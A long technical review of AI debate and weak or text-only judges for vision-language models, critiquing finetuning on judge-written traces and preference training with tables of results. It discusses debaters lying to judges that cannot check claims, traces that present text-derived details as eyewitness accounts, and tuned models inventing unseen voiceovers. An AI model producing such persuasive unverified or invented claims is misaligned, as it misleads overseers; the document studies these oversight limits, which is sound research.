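An October 2026 study makes the case for AI judges look weaker. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate 100 pairs of claims about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose a claim before the debate and again after it. Human accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy left people about where they started. The AI judges varied:

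| Judge | Before the debate (%) | After (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85 | 90.40 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93 | 95.96 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84 | 91.33 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36 | 84.85 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26 | 78.95 | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | below 0.01 |

GPT-5.2's improvement is barely statistically significant, and Claude Sonnet 4's decline is not significant. The clearest harm was to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model whose accuracy fell to near chance.

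The contrast in the title is sharper than the one in the results. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the people to start with a false belief about the topic, so people had far more room to improve than models that were already 85 or 90 percent accurate. When the researchers prompted the models to hold true or false beliefs, the models' accuracy fell to about 50 percent, and debate then raised it to 60.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 60.9 percent for GPT-4o. Debate hardly changed the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and no small open model improved significantly.

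Carro and colleagues did not measure whether the judges checked anything, and these topics gave them less to check. A judge can trace a program to test a claim about it, but it can't tell from a transcript whether a particular aircraft carried paying passengers, so it has to fall back on what it already believes. Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have done this. After the debates, the copies with a true belief became slightly more accurate (91.4 to 93.4 percent), and the copies with a false belief became less accurate (13.1 to 8.1 percent).

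### What a text-only judge can check

Adhikari and Lapata's judge can probably meet the first of the two conditions, since models that see an image usually know more about it than a judge that doesn't. *HumanVQA* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about images, with and without the images. GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4 percent with them and 54.3 percent without, and GPT-4.1 scored 87.0 and 59.6 percent. The margin may be much smaller on contested questions, because Adhikari and Lapata's debaters were right on only about 42 percent of theirs and the judge is a far larger language model than the debaters.

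Whether the judge can meet the second condition depends on what the debaters disagree about. Suppose both say that a diagram shows a right-angled triangle with short sides of 3 and 4, but one gives the longest side as 5 and the other as 6. The judge can calculate the answer itself, so it has everything it needs to test the claim, much like Elasky and colleagues' judges. But if one debater reads the short sides as 3 and 4 and the other reads them as 3 and 5, both can calculate correctly and the judge can't check which reading is right. This is closer to Khan and colleagues' debates without quotations, in which lying was easier.

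In the second case, the judge can only compare the two accounts with other text. If it finds no contradiction, it has to repeat what one debater told it, as it did with the tandem bicycle. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggests that this is risky. In its experiment, language models argued for true and false claims to people, and both kinds of claim were equally persuasive to those with little confidence in their initial answer. False claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. A text-only judge will seldom have reason to be that confident about a visual detail such as the colour of an umbrella.

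For images, the equivalent of a verified quotation is a real piece of the image, like the pixels in Irving and colleagues' original game. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* describes a newer version in which the judge sees 4 of an image's 36 cells, chosen by the competing players. A text-only judge cannot see any of the cells. The nearest substitute would be text from an independent tool, such as a program that reads the printed labels on a chart, but Adhikari and Lapata's judge does not receive any such text.

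Giving the judge the image would make such checks possible, but the judge might not carry them out. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested vision-language models as judges of answers about images, with and without the image. Seeing the image improved their accuracy by less than 3 percent on one benchmark and less than 5 percent on another. Their accuracy also fell when the more informative answer was misleading more often. Yet the same models could spot conflicts between an answer and the image. Like gpt-oss-20B with its few lines of code, they often ruled without checking the claim, even though they had what they needed to check it.

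## Finetuning on the judge's explanations

When the judge has to rely on a debater's claim about a visual detail, its verdict may be little better than a guess. Adhikari and Lapata still turn almost every verdict into a training example, right or wrong, so about four in ten of the explanations from debates and nearly half of those from consultancies support a wrong answer. They use the correct answers only to score the finetuned students.

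### From a verdict to a reasoning trace

The judge's text would make a poor finetuning target because most of it scores premises and compares debaters, and a student answering a question about a photograph has no debaters to compare. *Parameters vs. Context*, a 2026 paper on finetuning text-only models with debates, addresses the same problem by condensing each debate into short records so that the model doesn't pick up the surface language of debating.

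Adhikari and Lapata have a language model rewrite the judgment, and they use the same Qwen model that did the judging. It receives the question, both answers, both image descriptions and the judgment, but not the image. The prompt sets out four steps:

1. List the premises that led the judge to its answer.
2. List the observations in both descriptions that are relevant to that answer.
3. Keep the premises and observations that can explain the answer.
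4. Write a detailed answer from them "as if you can see the image", without mentioning the debaters, their descriptions or the judgment.

The resulting reasoning traces average about 110 tokens. For the photograph of people in a boat, the trace's answer is yes, the blue umbrella is under the black one. The trace describes the black umbrella as being at the front of the boat, with the blue one "directly below it", where it "appears partially obscured by the black umbrella".

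Neither the language model that wrote this trace nor the judge received the photograph, though the trace reads like an eyewitness account. A debater may have observed the overlap and reported it, or the language model may have invented it to make the answer more convincing, and the student gets the same confidently worded sentence in both cases.

The rewriting also removes doubt. A judgment contains low scores and objections, but step 3 keeps only what supports the verdict, and the prompt calls the verdict "the correct answer" whether or not it is correct. The traces can therefore be equally confident whether the verdict was close or clear. Their details may come from the losing debater's description, as long as they fit the winner's answer.

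The umbrella trace gives its answer before its reasons. A student that learns this order writes yes or no before any reasoning, so the explanation can't change the answer. The prompt doesn't specify the order, and Adhikari and Lapata print only one trace, so it is unclear how common this order is.

### The training set-up

A training example consists of an image *I*, a question *q* and a trace, whose tokens are χ₁, χ₂ and so on. In supervised finetuning, the student receives the image and the question, and training lowers the loss

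L = −Σₜ log P(χₜ | I, q, χ₁, …, χₜ₋₁)

which is small when the student assigns a high probability to each token of the trace given the ones before it. The loss falls as the student's text gets closer to the trace, whether or not the trace is true.

Ordinary finetuning adjusts all of a model's parameters. Adhikari and Lapata use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction next to some of the model's matrices. Liang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Debaters*, who build on LoRA to train a single model to debate with itself, give the standard formula for the output of such a layer:

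h = W₀x + (α/r) · BAx

Here *x* is the incoming vector and W₀ is the original, frozen matrix. A has only *r* rows and B only *r* columns, so A reduces *x* to *r* numbers and B expands them back to full length. The factor α/r scales the correction. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With *r* = 4, A and B together contain 32,768, or 0.2 percent as many.

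Adhikari and Lapata set *r* to 4 and α to 8 because their training sets are small, and a correction with few parameters is less able to memorise individual examples. They apply the correction to the matrices that compute queries, keys and values in the model's attention layers. These matrices determine how much each token draws on other tokens, including image tokens, and what information it takes from them. Adhikari and Lapata don't report the learning rate or the number of passes through the data.

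| Benchmark | Traces from debates | Traces from consultancies | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 1,610 | 3,220 | 540 |
| MMMU | 2,991 | 5,978 | 847 |
| MME | 4,058 | 8,120 | 2,374 |
| Total | 8,659 | 17,318 | 3,761 |

When four models disagree on a yes/no question, they split either three to one, which gives three disagreeing pairs, or two to two, which gives four. Each disagreeing pair produces one debate, so MME's roughly 4,100 debates must come from between 1,020 and 1,360 different questions. The student gets three or four explanations for nearly all of these questions, and because the judge rules on each debate separately, some may defend yes and others no.

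Each student trains on traces from two benchmarks and is tested on the third, so it can't have memorised the test answers. The student tested on MathVista, for example, trains on 7,049 debate traces from MMMU and MME. Each test covers all of the benchmark's questions, including those on which the debaters agreed.

The four students have about seven billion parameters each. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL had also been debaters, but LLaVA-1.5, an older and weaker model, and Qwen2-VL, the predecessor of Qwen2.5-VL, had not. After training, a student answers alone, without a debate.

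### Results for four students

These are the accuracies before and after finetuning, in percent. The aggregate is the overall figure Adhikari and Lapata report, and the last column is the plain average of the three benchmark scores.

| Student and traces | MMMU | MME | MathVista | Aggregate | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, before | 33.5 | 69.1 | 33.7 | 56.0 | 45.4 |
| Consultancy | 33.3 | 59.3 | 37.6 | 50.4 | 43.4 |
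| Debate | 36.6 | 75.4 | 44.4 | 62.3 | 52.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, before | 46.4 | 74.6 | 68.5 | 67.4 | 63.2 |
| Consultancy | 47.2 | 84.9 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 67.2 |
| Debate | 49.4 | 85.4 | 70.2 | 75.2 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, before | 44.5 | 77.5 | 56.7 | 67.1 | 59.6 |
| Consultancy | 49.9 | 88.5 | 47.6 | 74.0 | 62.0 |
| Debate | 51.1 | 87.8 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, before | 46.6 | 82.9 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 66.6 |
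| Consultancy | 51.1 | 87.5 | 58.5 | 75.2 | 65.7 |
| Debate | 51.9 | 87.4 | 71.5 | 77.2 | 70.3 |

Debate traces raised 11 of the 12 benchmark scores, but Qwen2-VL's score on MathVista fell from 56.7 to 53.0 percent. Consultancy traces lowered four scores, three of them by a lot. On MathVista, Qwen2-VL dropped to 47.6 percent and Qwen2.5-VL dropped from 70.3 to 58.5 percent, while LLaVA-1.5 lost almost ten points on MME. Adhikari and Lapata describe "consistent gains" and write that both protocols improve on the original models, which is nearly right for debate but wrong for consultancy.

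The aggregate hides some of these losses. Adhikari and Lapata don't define it, but weighting each benchmark by its number of questions reproduces all twelve figures to within 0.1 point:

aggregate = (847 × MMMU + 2,374 × MME + 540 × MathVista) ÷ 3,761

MME therefore makes up 63 percent of the aggregate, MMMU 23 percent and MathVista 14 percent. For Qwen2-VL with debate traces, the formula gives 74.5, compared with a reported 74.6. That is 7.5 points above the model's original score, and MME accounts for 6.5 of those points. The unweighted average of the three benchmarks rises by only 4.4 points.

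With consultancy traces, Qwen2.5-VL gains 2.2 points on the aggregate but loses 0.9 on the plain average. With debate traces, all four students improve on both measures, by 4.2 to 7.8 points on the aggregate and 3.7 to 6.7 on the plain average.

Adhikari and Lapata present their traces as a way to teach reasoning. For judging that claim, the plain average is more useful than the aggregate, and the separate scores are more useful than either. The aggregate is accurate as the share of all questions that a student answered correctly, but most of MME's subtasks test perception with yes/no questions.

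Some of the gains are also small in absolute terms. On MathVista, Qwen2.5-VL gains 1.2 points, which is six or seven questions, and LLaVA-OneVision gains 1.7 points, which is nine. The standard error of a score near 70 percent on 540 questions is about two points, so both results are compatible with no change. Adhikari and Lapata report neither error bars nor repeated training runs. LLaVA-1.5's gain of 10.7 points on MathVista, or about 58 questions, is much too large to dismiss this way, and so are the MME gains.

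### Twice as many traces, worse results

A disagreement between two models produces one debate but two consultancies, so the consultancy students had twice as many traces to learn from. They still did worse than the debate students in 10 of 12 comparisons. The exceptions were the two Qwen models on MME, where consultancy was ahead by 0.7 and 0.1 points.

The consultancy students also had more correct traces. Based on the judge's accuracy, roughly 9,200 of the 17,318 consultancy traces support the right answer and about 8,100 support a wrong one. Of the 8,659 debate traces, about 5,100 support the right answer and about 3,500 support a wrong one. The extra correct examples evidently didn't make up for the extra wrong ones.

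Many of the consultancy traces probably also contradict each other, because consultants tended to win whether or not they were right. If both models in a pair win on a yes/no question, the student receives the same image and question twice, with an explanation for yes and another for no. A debate has only one verdict, so a single pair can't produce this conflict, although different pairs still can.

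However, the comparison has a flaw. If every student made the same number of passes through its data, the consultancy students received twice as many updates and could have drifted further from the original model. Training on a random half of the consultancy traces would have separated the effect of the extra updates from that of trace quality, but Adhikari and Lapata don't report such a run.

Two results also account for more than half of debate's total advantage: LLaVA-1.5 on MME, where the gap is 16.1 points, and Qwen2.5-VL on MathVista, where it is 13.0. Debate leads by an average of 4.1 points across all 12 comparisons, and by 2.0 without these two. Debate traces do seem to be better, but much of their benefit comes from avoiding a few severe losses.

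### What changed between May and November

*Debating for Better Reasoning*, the May version of Adhikari and Lapata's (2025) paper, tested only LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OneVision. It doesn't include the one loss from debate traces, because that loss belongs to a student they added later. It also reported plain averages instead of the weighted aggregate.

The training data differed as well. For the MMMU test, the students in the May version trained only on MathVista, which gave them 1,610 debate traces. Adhikari and Lapata explained that MME had far more disagreements than MathVista, and that a model trained on both "tends to learn the yes/no QA task ignoring multiple-choice questions". The published version omits this warning. Its students trained on both datasets, which raised the number of debate traces to 5,668, 72 percent of them from MME.

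LLaVA-OneVision's LoRA settings changed too, from *r* = 8 and α = 8 to *r* = 4 and α = 8. This halves the size of the correction matrices and doubles the factor α/r from 1 to 2. Its scores moved as follows:

| LLaVA-OneVision | MMMU | MME | MathVista | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 46.4 | 74.6 | 68.5 | 63.2 |
| Consultancy, May | 47.7 | 80.3 | 67.0 | 65.0 |
| Consultancy, November | 47.2 | 84.9 | 69.4 | 67.2 |
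| Debate, May | 51.1 | 82.1 | 69.4 | 67.5 |
| Debate, November | 49.4 | 85.4 | 70.2 | 68.3 |

For MME and MathVista, the mixture of benchmarks stayed the same and the scores rose, presumably because of the new settings. The mixture changed only for MMMU, which is also the only benchmark where the scores fell. That fits the warning about yes/no data, but the drop with debate traces is just 1.7 points, or about 14 questions.

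Limiting how much any one dataset contributes might have helped. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), which finetunes a vision-language model to judge answers about images, does this by taking at most 10,000 examples from each source dataset.

The changes also affect the comparison between protocols. Consultancy traces lowered LLaVA-OneVision's MathVista score by 1.5 points with the May settings but raised it by 0.9 with the November settings. Debate's lead in the plain average shrank from 2.5 points to 1.2. Changing the settings moved the consultancy scores on MME by 4.6 points, more than most of the differences between debate and consultancy in the final table.

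LLaVA-1.5's scores raise a different problem, because they are identical in the paper's May and November versions. According to the May appendix, Adhikari and Lapata trained this model with *r* = 8 and α = 16. According to the November appendix, they used *r* = 4 and α = 8 for every model, and they had changed the training data for the MMMU test. New training runs would be unlikely to reproduce all six finetuned scores exactly. The most likely explanation is that the published table reuses the old LLaVA-1.5 results. If so, the table combines results from two different set-ups.

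### Other traces written without the image

No independent group seems to have published a replication of this finetuning experiment, but several have trained vision-language models on traces that text-only models wrote from descriptions, without a debate. The closest parallel is *SFT or RL?* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2025), whose results are much less encouraging.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each image, then gave the description and the question to DeepSeek-R1, a strong text-only reasoning model. A second language model removed references to the "caption" and similar phrases so that the reasoning appeared to come from the image. Unlike Adhikari and Lapata, Chen and colleagues threw out reasoning traces that reached the wrong answer.

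The share of questions kept varied greatly with the type of image. The process kept 94 percent of about 54,000 questions on figures from scientific papers, but only 32 percent of about 20,500 questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. Some of the losses came from a separate filter that removed traces the rewriting had changed too much. Chen and colleagues also left a large set of geometry problems out of the finetuning data because the descriptions kept including things that weren't in the diagrams. Adhikari and Lapata have no comparable filter, so a trace based on a bad description stays in their data.

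Finetuning on the checked traces still made the student models worse. The three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL averaged 31.8 percent on six mathematical benchmarks, including MathVista, before finetuning. Its average fell to 21.6 percent after training on 25,000 traces and to 12.7 percent after training on 126,000. The seven-billion-parameter version, one of Adhikari and Lapata's student models, lost about half of its original score after training on the larger set.

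Chen and colleagues attribute the damage to the students copying the style of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including its hesitations and moments of apparent self-correction, without reasoning any better. Finetuning the three-billion-parameter model on 55,000 traces containing such moments lowered its score to 21.3 percent.

Adhikari and Lapata's students mostly improved, perhaps because the traces, at least in the printed example, are much shorter and contain no hesitation. Their smaller training sets are a less convincing explanation. When Chen and colleagues finetuned a student on only 5,000 traces before reinforcement learning, it ended up 13.5 percent worse than with reinforcement learning alone. No experiment has separately varied the length of the traces, the number of traces and the use of LoRA.

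The most direct comparison is on the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, which both groups finetuned and tested on MathVista. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, it scored 59.6 percent after reinforcement learning alone and 43.7 percent when they finetuned it on traces first. The smaller drop in its score in Adhikari and Lapata's experiment therefore doesn't look accidental. Wrong verdicts can't be the whole reason, because Chen and colleagues had removed the traces with wrong answers.

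In *R1-Onevision*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) regard finetuning on such traces as a foundation for later gains, whereas Chen and colleagues found that it got in the way. Yang and colleagues also used DeepSeek-R1, but gave it more exact descriptions, such as plotting code for charts and circuit code for circuit diagrams. They prompted it to reason like someone who keeps returning to the image, and had GPT-4o delete inaccurate or inconsistent steps. Finetuning on about 155,000 of these examples, followed by reinforcement learning with correct answers, produced a model that beat Qwen2.5-VL on several mathematical benchmarks. The quality of the descriptions may explain why the two groups reached different conclusions, though they also used different images and reinforcement learning data.

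Both groups hide from the student that the traces came from text. *VTPerception-R1* (2025) puts a tighter limit on what the text-only model may claim. It combines a caption, an object detector's output and any printed text into one description, and tells the language model to use only this description and the question. Under such a rule, the umbrella trace could mention an overlap only if the description did. The rule doesn't correct errors in the description, but it should reduce the number of new ones the language model adds.

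*MR. Judge* (2025) trains vision-language models to judge other models' responses, using explanations by a text-only reasoning model from the same family as Adhikari and Lapata's judge. Because an image description may lack the visual detail needed to pick the better response, the text-only model's prompt includes a hint about which one is correct. This makes its conclusions reliable, but the model is then explaining a decision it was given rather than supervising.

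### Debate data built from correct answers

Liang and colleagues keep the debate format but replace the judge with an answer key. They sample several responses to each question from one model and sort them into correct and incorrect. They then train the student to produce a correct response when given the image, the question and a mixture of these responses. Some examples require it to reject a mistake that the other responses share, and others require it to keep a correct answer despite misleading ones. Adhikari and Lapata's students never see competing answers, so they can learn the judge's conclusions but get no practice in weighing one answer against another.

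Even with correct targets, the results depended on the student. LLaVA-1.6 with 13 billion parameters rose from 35.0 to 38.4 percent on MMMU and from 41.1 to 44.4 percent on MMStar, another collection of multiple-choice questions about images. Qwen2.5-VL with three billion parameters gained 1.2 points on MMStar but fell from 53.1 to 49.5 percent on MMMU. An ordinary debate without any finetuning lowered the same model's MMMU score further, to 48.3 percent, so the training can't account for the whole drop. Liang and colleagues also changed the architecture by adding many small LoRA-style corrections and a mechanism that selects among them, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the data.

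## Finetuning on the judge's preferences

Adhikari and Lapata's student models learned to imitate text that a language model had written without the image. Preference training usually avoids this because both outputs in a preference pair come from models that received the image, often from the student itself, and the judge only picks the better one. A text-only judge therefore can't add its own invented details to the training data, although it can still pick an output that contains details the student invented.

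### How direct preference optimization works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually penalises the student for drifting from its original behaviour. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single loss on the preference pairs can achieve the same trade-off between reward and drift.

Let r(x, y) be the reward for output *y* given input *x*, which here includes the image or video. The model that best balances reward against drift gives each output the probability

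π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) ÷ Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the student from before training. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible output. But the formula can be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

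In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences, the probability of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Z(x) is the same for both outputs, so it cancels. With y_w as the preferred output, y_l as the rejected one and π as the student, the loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

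where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term inside the brackets measures how much more probable the preferred output has become since training began. The second measures the same for the rejected output. The loss falls as the first pulls ahead of the second, and pairs that the student still orders wrongly have the most influence on training. The penalty for drifting needs no term of its own because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the reference model already builds it into the loss.

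A student trained with a small β moves much further from the reference model before the loss levels off. At the start of training, the student and the reference model are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the rejected one, so the preferred output becomes four times as likely relative to the rejected one. With β = 0.5, the loss falls to 0.41. With β = 0.1, the same change only lowers it to 0.63, and the relative likelihood would have to rise by a factor of 1,024 for the loss to reach 0.41.

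The loss depends only on how the probability of the preferred output changes relative to that of the rejected one. If the preferred output becomes half as probable and the rejected one an eighth as probable, the loss is again 0.41 (with β = 0.5), even though the student is now less likely to produce the preferred output. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) guard against this by adding a second loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred output.

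### Five descriptions and a sarcasm score

*Can a Unimodal Language Agent Provide Preferences* (Mim, Morris and colleagues, 2025) used direct preference optimization to train a video model on the preferences of a text-only judge. The student, LLaVA-Video, describes short clips so that a language model can tell whether the last line of dialogue is sarcastic. The clips come from MUStARD, a collection of 690 television scenes, with 551 for training and 139 for testing. The judge in the main experiments is DeepSeek-R1-7B, which is weaker than the student in that it cannot see the video.

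The method has four steps:

1. The video model receives eight frames from a clip and describes them five times, each time with a different prompt. One prompt asks for a detailed account of what is happening, another for facial expressions that might show contrasting emotions, and another for a description that will help with detecting sarcasm.
2. The judge reads each description separately, together with the dialogue, and rates the likelihood that the scene is sarcastic from 1 to 10.
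3. An algorithm takes the descriptions with the highest and lowest scores and makes them into a preference pair.
4. The video model trains on the pairs for five passes, using LoRA with *r* = 4. The judge does not change.

The third step needs the clip's true label as well as the judge's scores, because a high score means the judge thinks the clip is probably sarcastic, not that the description is good. Suppose the five descriptions score 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9. If the true label is "sarcastic", the algorithm marks the description that scored 9 as preferred and the one that scored 3 as rejected. If the true label is "not sarcastic", it does the opposite.

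Mim and colleagues call this condition "Without GT", meaning without ground truth. The name is accurate for the judge, which never receives the label, but the preferences still depend on the correct answers for all the training clips. The other two conditions also use labels. In "With ICL", the judge's prompt includes two scored examples, and the same algorithm builds the pairs. In "With GT", the judge receives the label and rates how helpful each description is for predicting it. Mim and colleagues don't report a version without labels, which would need another way to decide which description is better, such as prompting the judge to choose the more informative one.

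The algorithm doesn't require the preferred description to be good either. If the descriptions of a sarcastic scene score 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, the one that scored 3 becomes the preferred description, even though the judge still rated the scene as sincere after reading it.

### Results for six language models

At test time, the video model writes one description per clip, and a language model uses it together with the dialogue to classify the final line. Mim and colleagues repeated the experiment with six language models and with a second dataset, UR-FUNNY, where the task is to say whether a line from a TED talk is humorous. These are the accuracies in percent:

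| Language model | Sarcasm: line alone | With untuned description | With tuned description | Humour: line alone | With untuned description | With tuned description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 61.2 | 52.9 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 55.6 | 56.5 |
| Qwen-7B | 51.8 | 53.3 | 61.2 | 48.3 | 48.0 | 49.8 |
| Vicuna-30B | 56.1 | 48.3 | 52.7 | 49.9 | 49.4 | 50.7 |
| Llama2-7B | 53.5 | 50.8 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 53.5 |
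| Llama3.3-70B | 71.9 | 64.0 | 66.2 | 73.0 | 67.8 | 69.6 |
| Gemma2-2B | 52.5 | 53.7 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 57.7 |

The tuned descriptions beat the untuned ones in all 12 comparisons, by between 0.9 and 14.0 points. But in nine of the 12 cases, the language model did better with no description than with an untuned one. The tuned descriptions beat the spoken line alone in eight cases, but several of those scores are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. For Llama3.3-70B, by far the best of the six models, the line alone remained better on both tasks.

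DeepSeek-R1-7B's lead of 5.7 points over the line alone is eight clips out of 139. A score in this range has a standard error of about four points, so the lead could be chance. The 14-point gain over the untuned descriptions is less likely to be chance.

Some of that gain makes up for harm done by the untuned descriptions. With the line alone, DeepSeek-R1-7B recognised 64 percent of the sarcastic lines. Adding an untuned description lowered this to 40 percent, perhaps because a neutral account of a man on a couch makes a scene seem sincere. Tuned descriptions brought it back up to 65 percent. With them, 70 percent of the model's "sarcastic" verdicts were correct, compared with 62 percent for the line alone. The descriptions were of little use without the dialogue, when DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 48.9 percent with untuned descriptions and 50.4 percent with tuned ones.

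All of these scores measure how well a language model answers with the help of the descriptions, not how well the video model reasons. When Mim and colleagues gave the untuned video model the clip and the dialogue and asked it directly whether the line was sarcastic, it was right 51.8 percent of the time. They compare this with the 66.9 percent that DeepSeek-R1-7B reached with tuned descriptions, but they don't report the tuned video model's accuracy on the same question. In Adhikari and Lapata's experiment, by contrast, the students answered the benchmark questions themselves.

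Giving the judge the label seems to have hurt performance. "With GT" reached only about 58 percent on sarcasm, compared with 66.9 for "Without GT" and 65.1 for "With ICL". In "With GT", the judge has to guess which description would help. The other two conditions measure which description moved the judge's score in the right direction, using almost the same scoring prompt as the test.

Mim and colleagues also varied β while using a more general prompt at test time. Accuracy was 60.5 percent with β = 0.1, 57.1 with 0.5 and 53.3 with 0.8. The last figure is barely above the untuned model's 52.9 percent, as one would expect if a large β keeps the student from changing much.

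### Invented voiceovers

After tuning, the video model sometimes described voiceovers that did not exist. For a clip of a man and a woman lying among autumn leaves, it wrote that "the man's voiceover explains that they're happy and in love", while the woman's was more playful. The model had received frames without sound.

As a rough measure, Mim and colleagues counted the word "voice" in the descriptions. It never appeared in the untuned model's output, but it appeared 5 times in the "Without GT" condition, 34 times in "With GT" and once in "With ICL". The "With GT" model's description of the couple contains it 5 times, so the 34 occurrences may come from only a few clips. The count also misses invented details that use different words, such as a remark that the man's tone is serious.

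The prompts may have contributed, since one of the five is an instruction for the video model to describe "the speech tone of the speakers", which silent frames can't show. If the resulting descriptions mentioned a mocking or contrasting tone, they would have been useful evidence of sarcasm to a judge that couldn't check them, and the algorithm would have marked them as preferred.

Mim and colleagues also report that tuning made the descriptions more faithful to the videos, based on CLIP similarity. CLIP converts images and texts into vectors and is trained to place an image close to its matching text. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The "Without GT" model's description scored higher than the untuned model's for 109 of the 139 test clips and lower for 28.

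CLIP compares one overall vector for each image with one for the text, so a description that gets the people and the setting right can score higher on similarity despite an invented voiceover. The standard CLIP model also accepts only 77 tokens of text. The tuned descriptions are about 170 words long, and Mim and colleagues don't explain how they dealt with the excess. In the description of the couple, the first voiceover comes after 75 words, which is past the limit once punctuation is counted.

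To compare the judge with people, Mim and colleagues had 20 participants rate two descriptions for each of 12 scenes. The participants' preferences matched the judge's in 155 of 240 cases, or 64.6 percent. The majority sided with the judge in nine scenes and against it in one, and the other two were ties. The participants received the dialogue and the descriptions, but not the clip. Their agreement suggests that people draw similar conclusions about sarcasm from the same text. It does not show whether the text was true, since participants without the clip would have missed an invented voiceover too.

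### Captions in place of the video

An earlier method gave the language model an independent account of the video. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, had GPT-4V write detailed captions from ten frames per video. Their student answered 20,000 questions about videos six times each. ChatGPT, working only from text, received the question, a reference answer, the student's answer and the caption. It wrote a short explanation and gave a score from 1 to 5. For each question, Zhang and colleagues randomly picked one answer that scored at least 3 as preferred and one that scored below 3 as rejected. They dropped questions whose answers all scored at least 3 or all scored below 3, which left about 17,000 pairs.

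The caption lets the judge check an answer against something the student did not write, which Mim and colleagues' judge cannot do. However, a stronger model that sees the frames, GPT-4V, has to write the caption. ChatGPT wrote the reference answers from the same captions, so all the judge's information about the video comes from GPT-4V. If a caption is wrong, the reference answer may repeat the error.

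To test the substitution, Zhang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's scores with the scores GPT-4V gave when it received the frames. Excluding ties, the two models preferred the same answer in just over 70 percent of cases, and their scores had a moderate correlation of 0.47. Scoring all 120,000 answers cost less than $20, whereas 10,000 human preferences had cost an earlier project $3,000.

Training on the pairs raised the student's average accuracy on three video benchmarks from 62.65 to 70.75 percent. ChatGPT also graded these tests, so the student may partly have learned to write answers that ChatGPT grades highly. The grades also depend heavily on the version of ChatGPT. The same untuned student scored 74.8 percent with one version and 62.7 percent with another. The gain from preference training varied less, from 7.2 to 9.9 points across three versions.

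Zhang and colleagues also tried building pairs without a judge, using the reference answer as the preferred output and the student's own answer as the rejected one. This lowered accuracy by about 3 points, possibly because these two answers differ in style as well as correctness, while two answers from the same student mostly differ in content.

### Weaker and stronger judges compared

Neither Mim and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues trained their video models on preferences from a stronger judge. Other researchers have compared training on preferences from weaker and stronger judges, but their judges see the image, so "weaker" in those studies means less capable.

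*RLAIF-V* (2024) makes one of the most direct comparisons of judges. It finetunes the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on preferences from different judges, then measures what percentage of LLaVA's image descriptions mention objects that aren't in the image. Before training, 54.5 percent did. In two of the set-ups, the judge rates each claim in an output separately, and the output with fewer rejected claims is preferred.

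| Source of the preferences | Pairs that people agreed with (%) | Descriptions with hallucinated objects after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, 34 billion parameters, claim by claim | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| OmniLMM, 12 billion parameters, claim by claim | 90.0 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4V, from an existing dataset | 92.3 | 37.9 |
| Overall score for each output instead of claim by claim | 66.7 | 53.1 |

The larger judge produced a better student than the smaller one, but the scoring method mattered more. Training on a single overall score per output achieved almost nothing. The smaller judge also did better than GPT-4V, although that comparison is less controlled because the GPT-4V dataset contains outputs from a dozen other models.

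A model can improve by learning from judges no stronger than itself. Hernandez, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel*, had three vision-language models of similar ability answer questions and score one another's answers, with no answer key or stronger judge. They averaged the scores and kept only pairs with a large gap between the best and worst answer. LLaVA-1.5's score on MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 64.3 to 72.5 percent after three rounds of training. A version trained on GPT-4V's preferences scored 64.0. The panel's first round alone used 300,000 pairs, nearly four times as many as the GPT-4V version, so the extra data may explain part of the difference.

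Yu and colleagues got better preferences from a mid-sized judge by giving it a checklist for each question. The judge, Qwen3-VL with 30 billion parameters, picked the better of two outputs 71.7 percent of the time on average across five benchmarks, and 74.8 percent with the checklists, about the same as GPT-5.4 without them. But stronger models wrote the checklists, which include reference answers, so the weaker judge receives much of the stronger models' knowledge as text.

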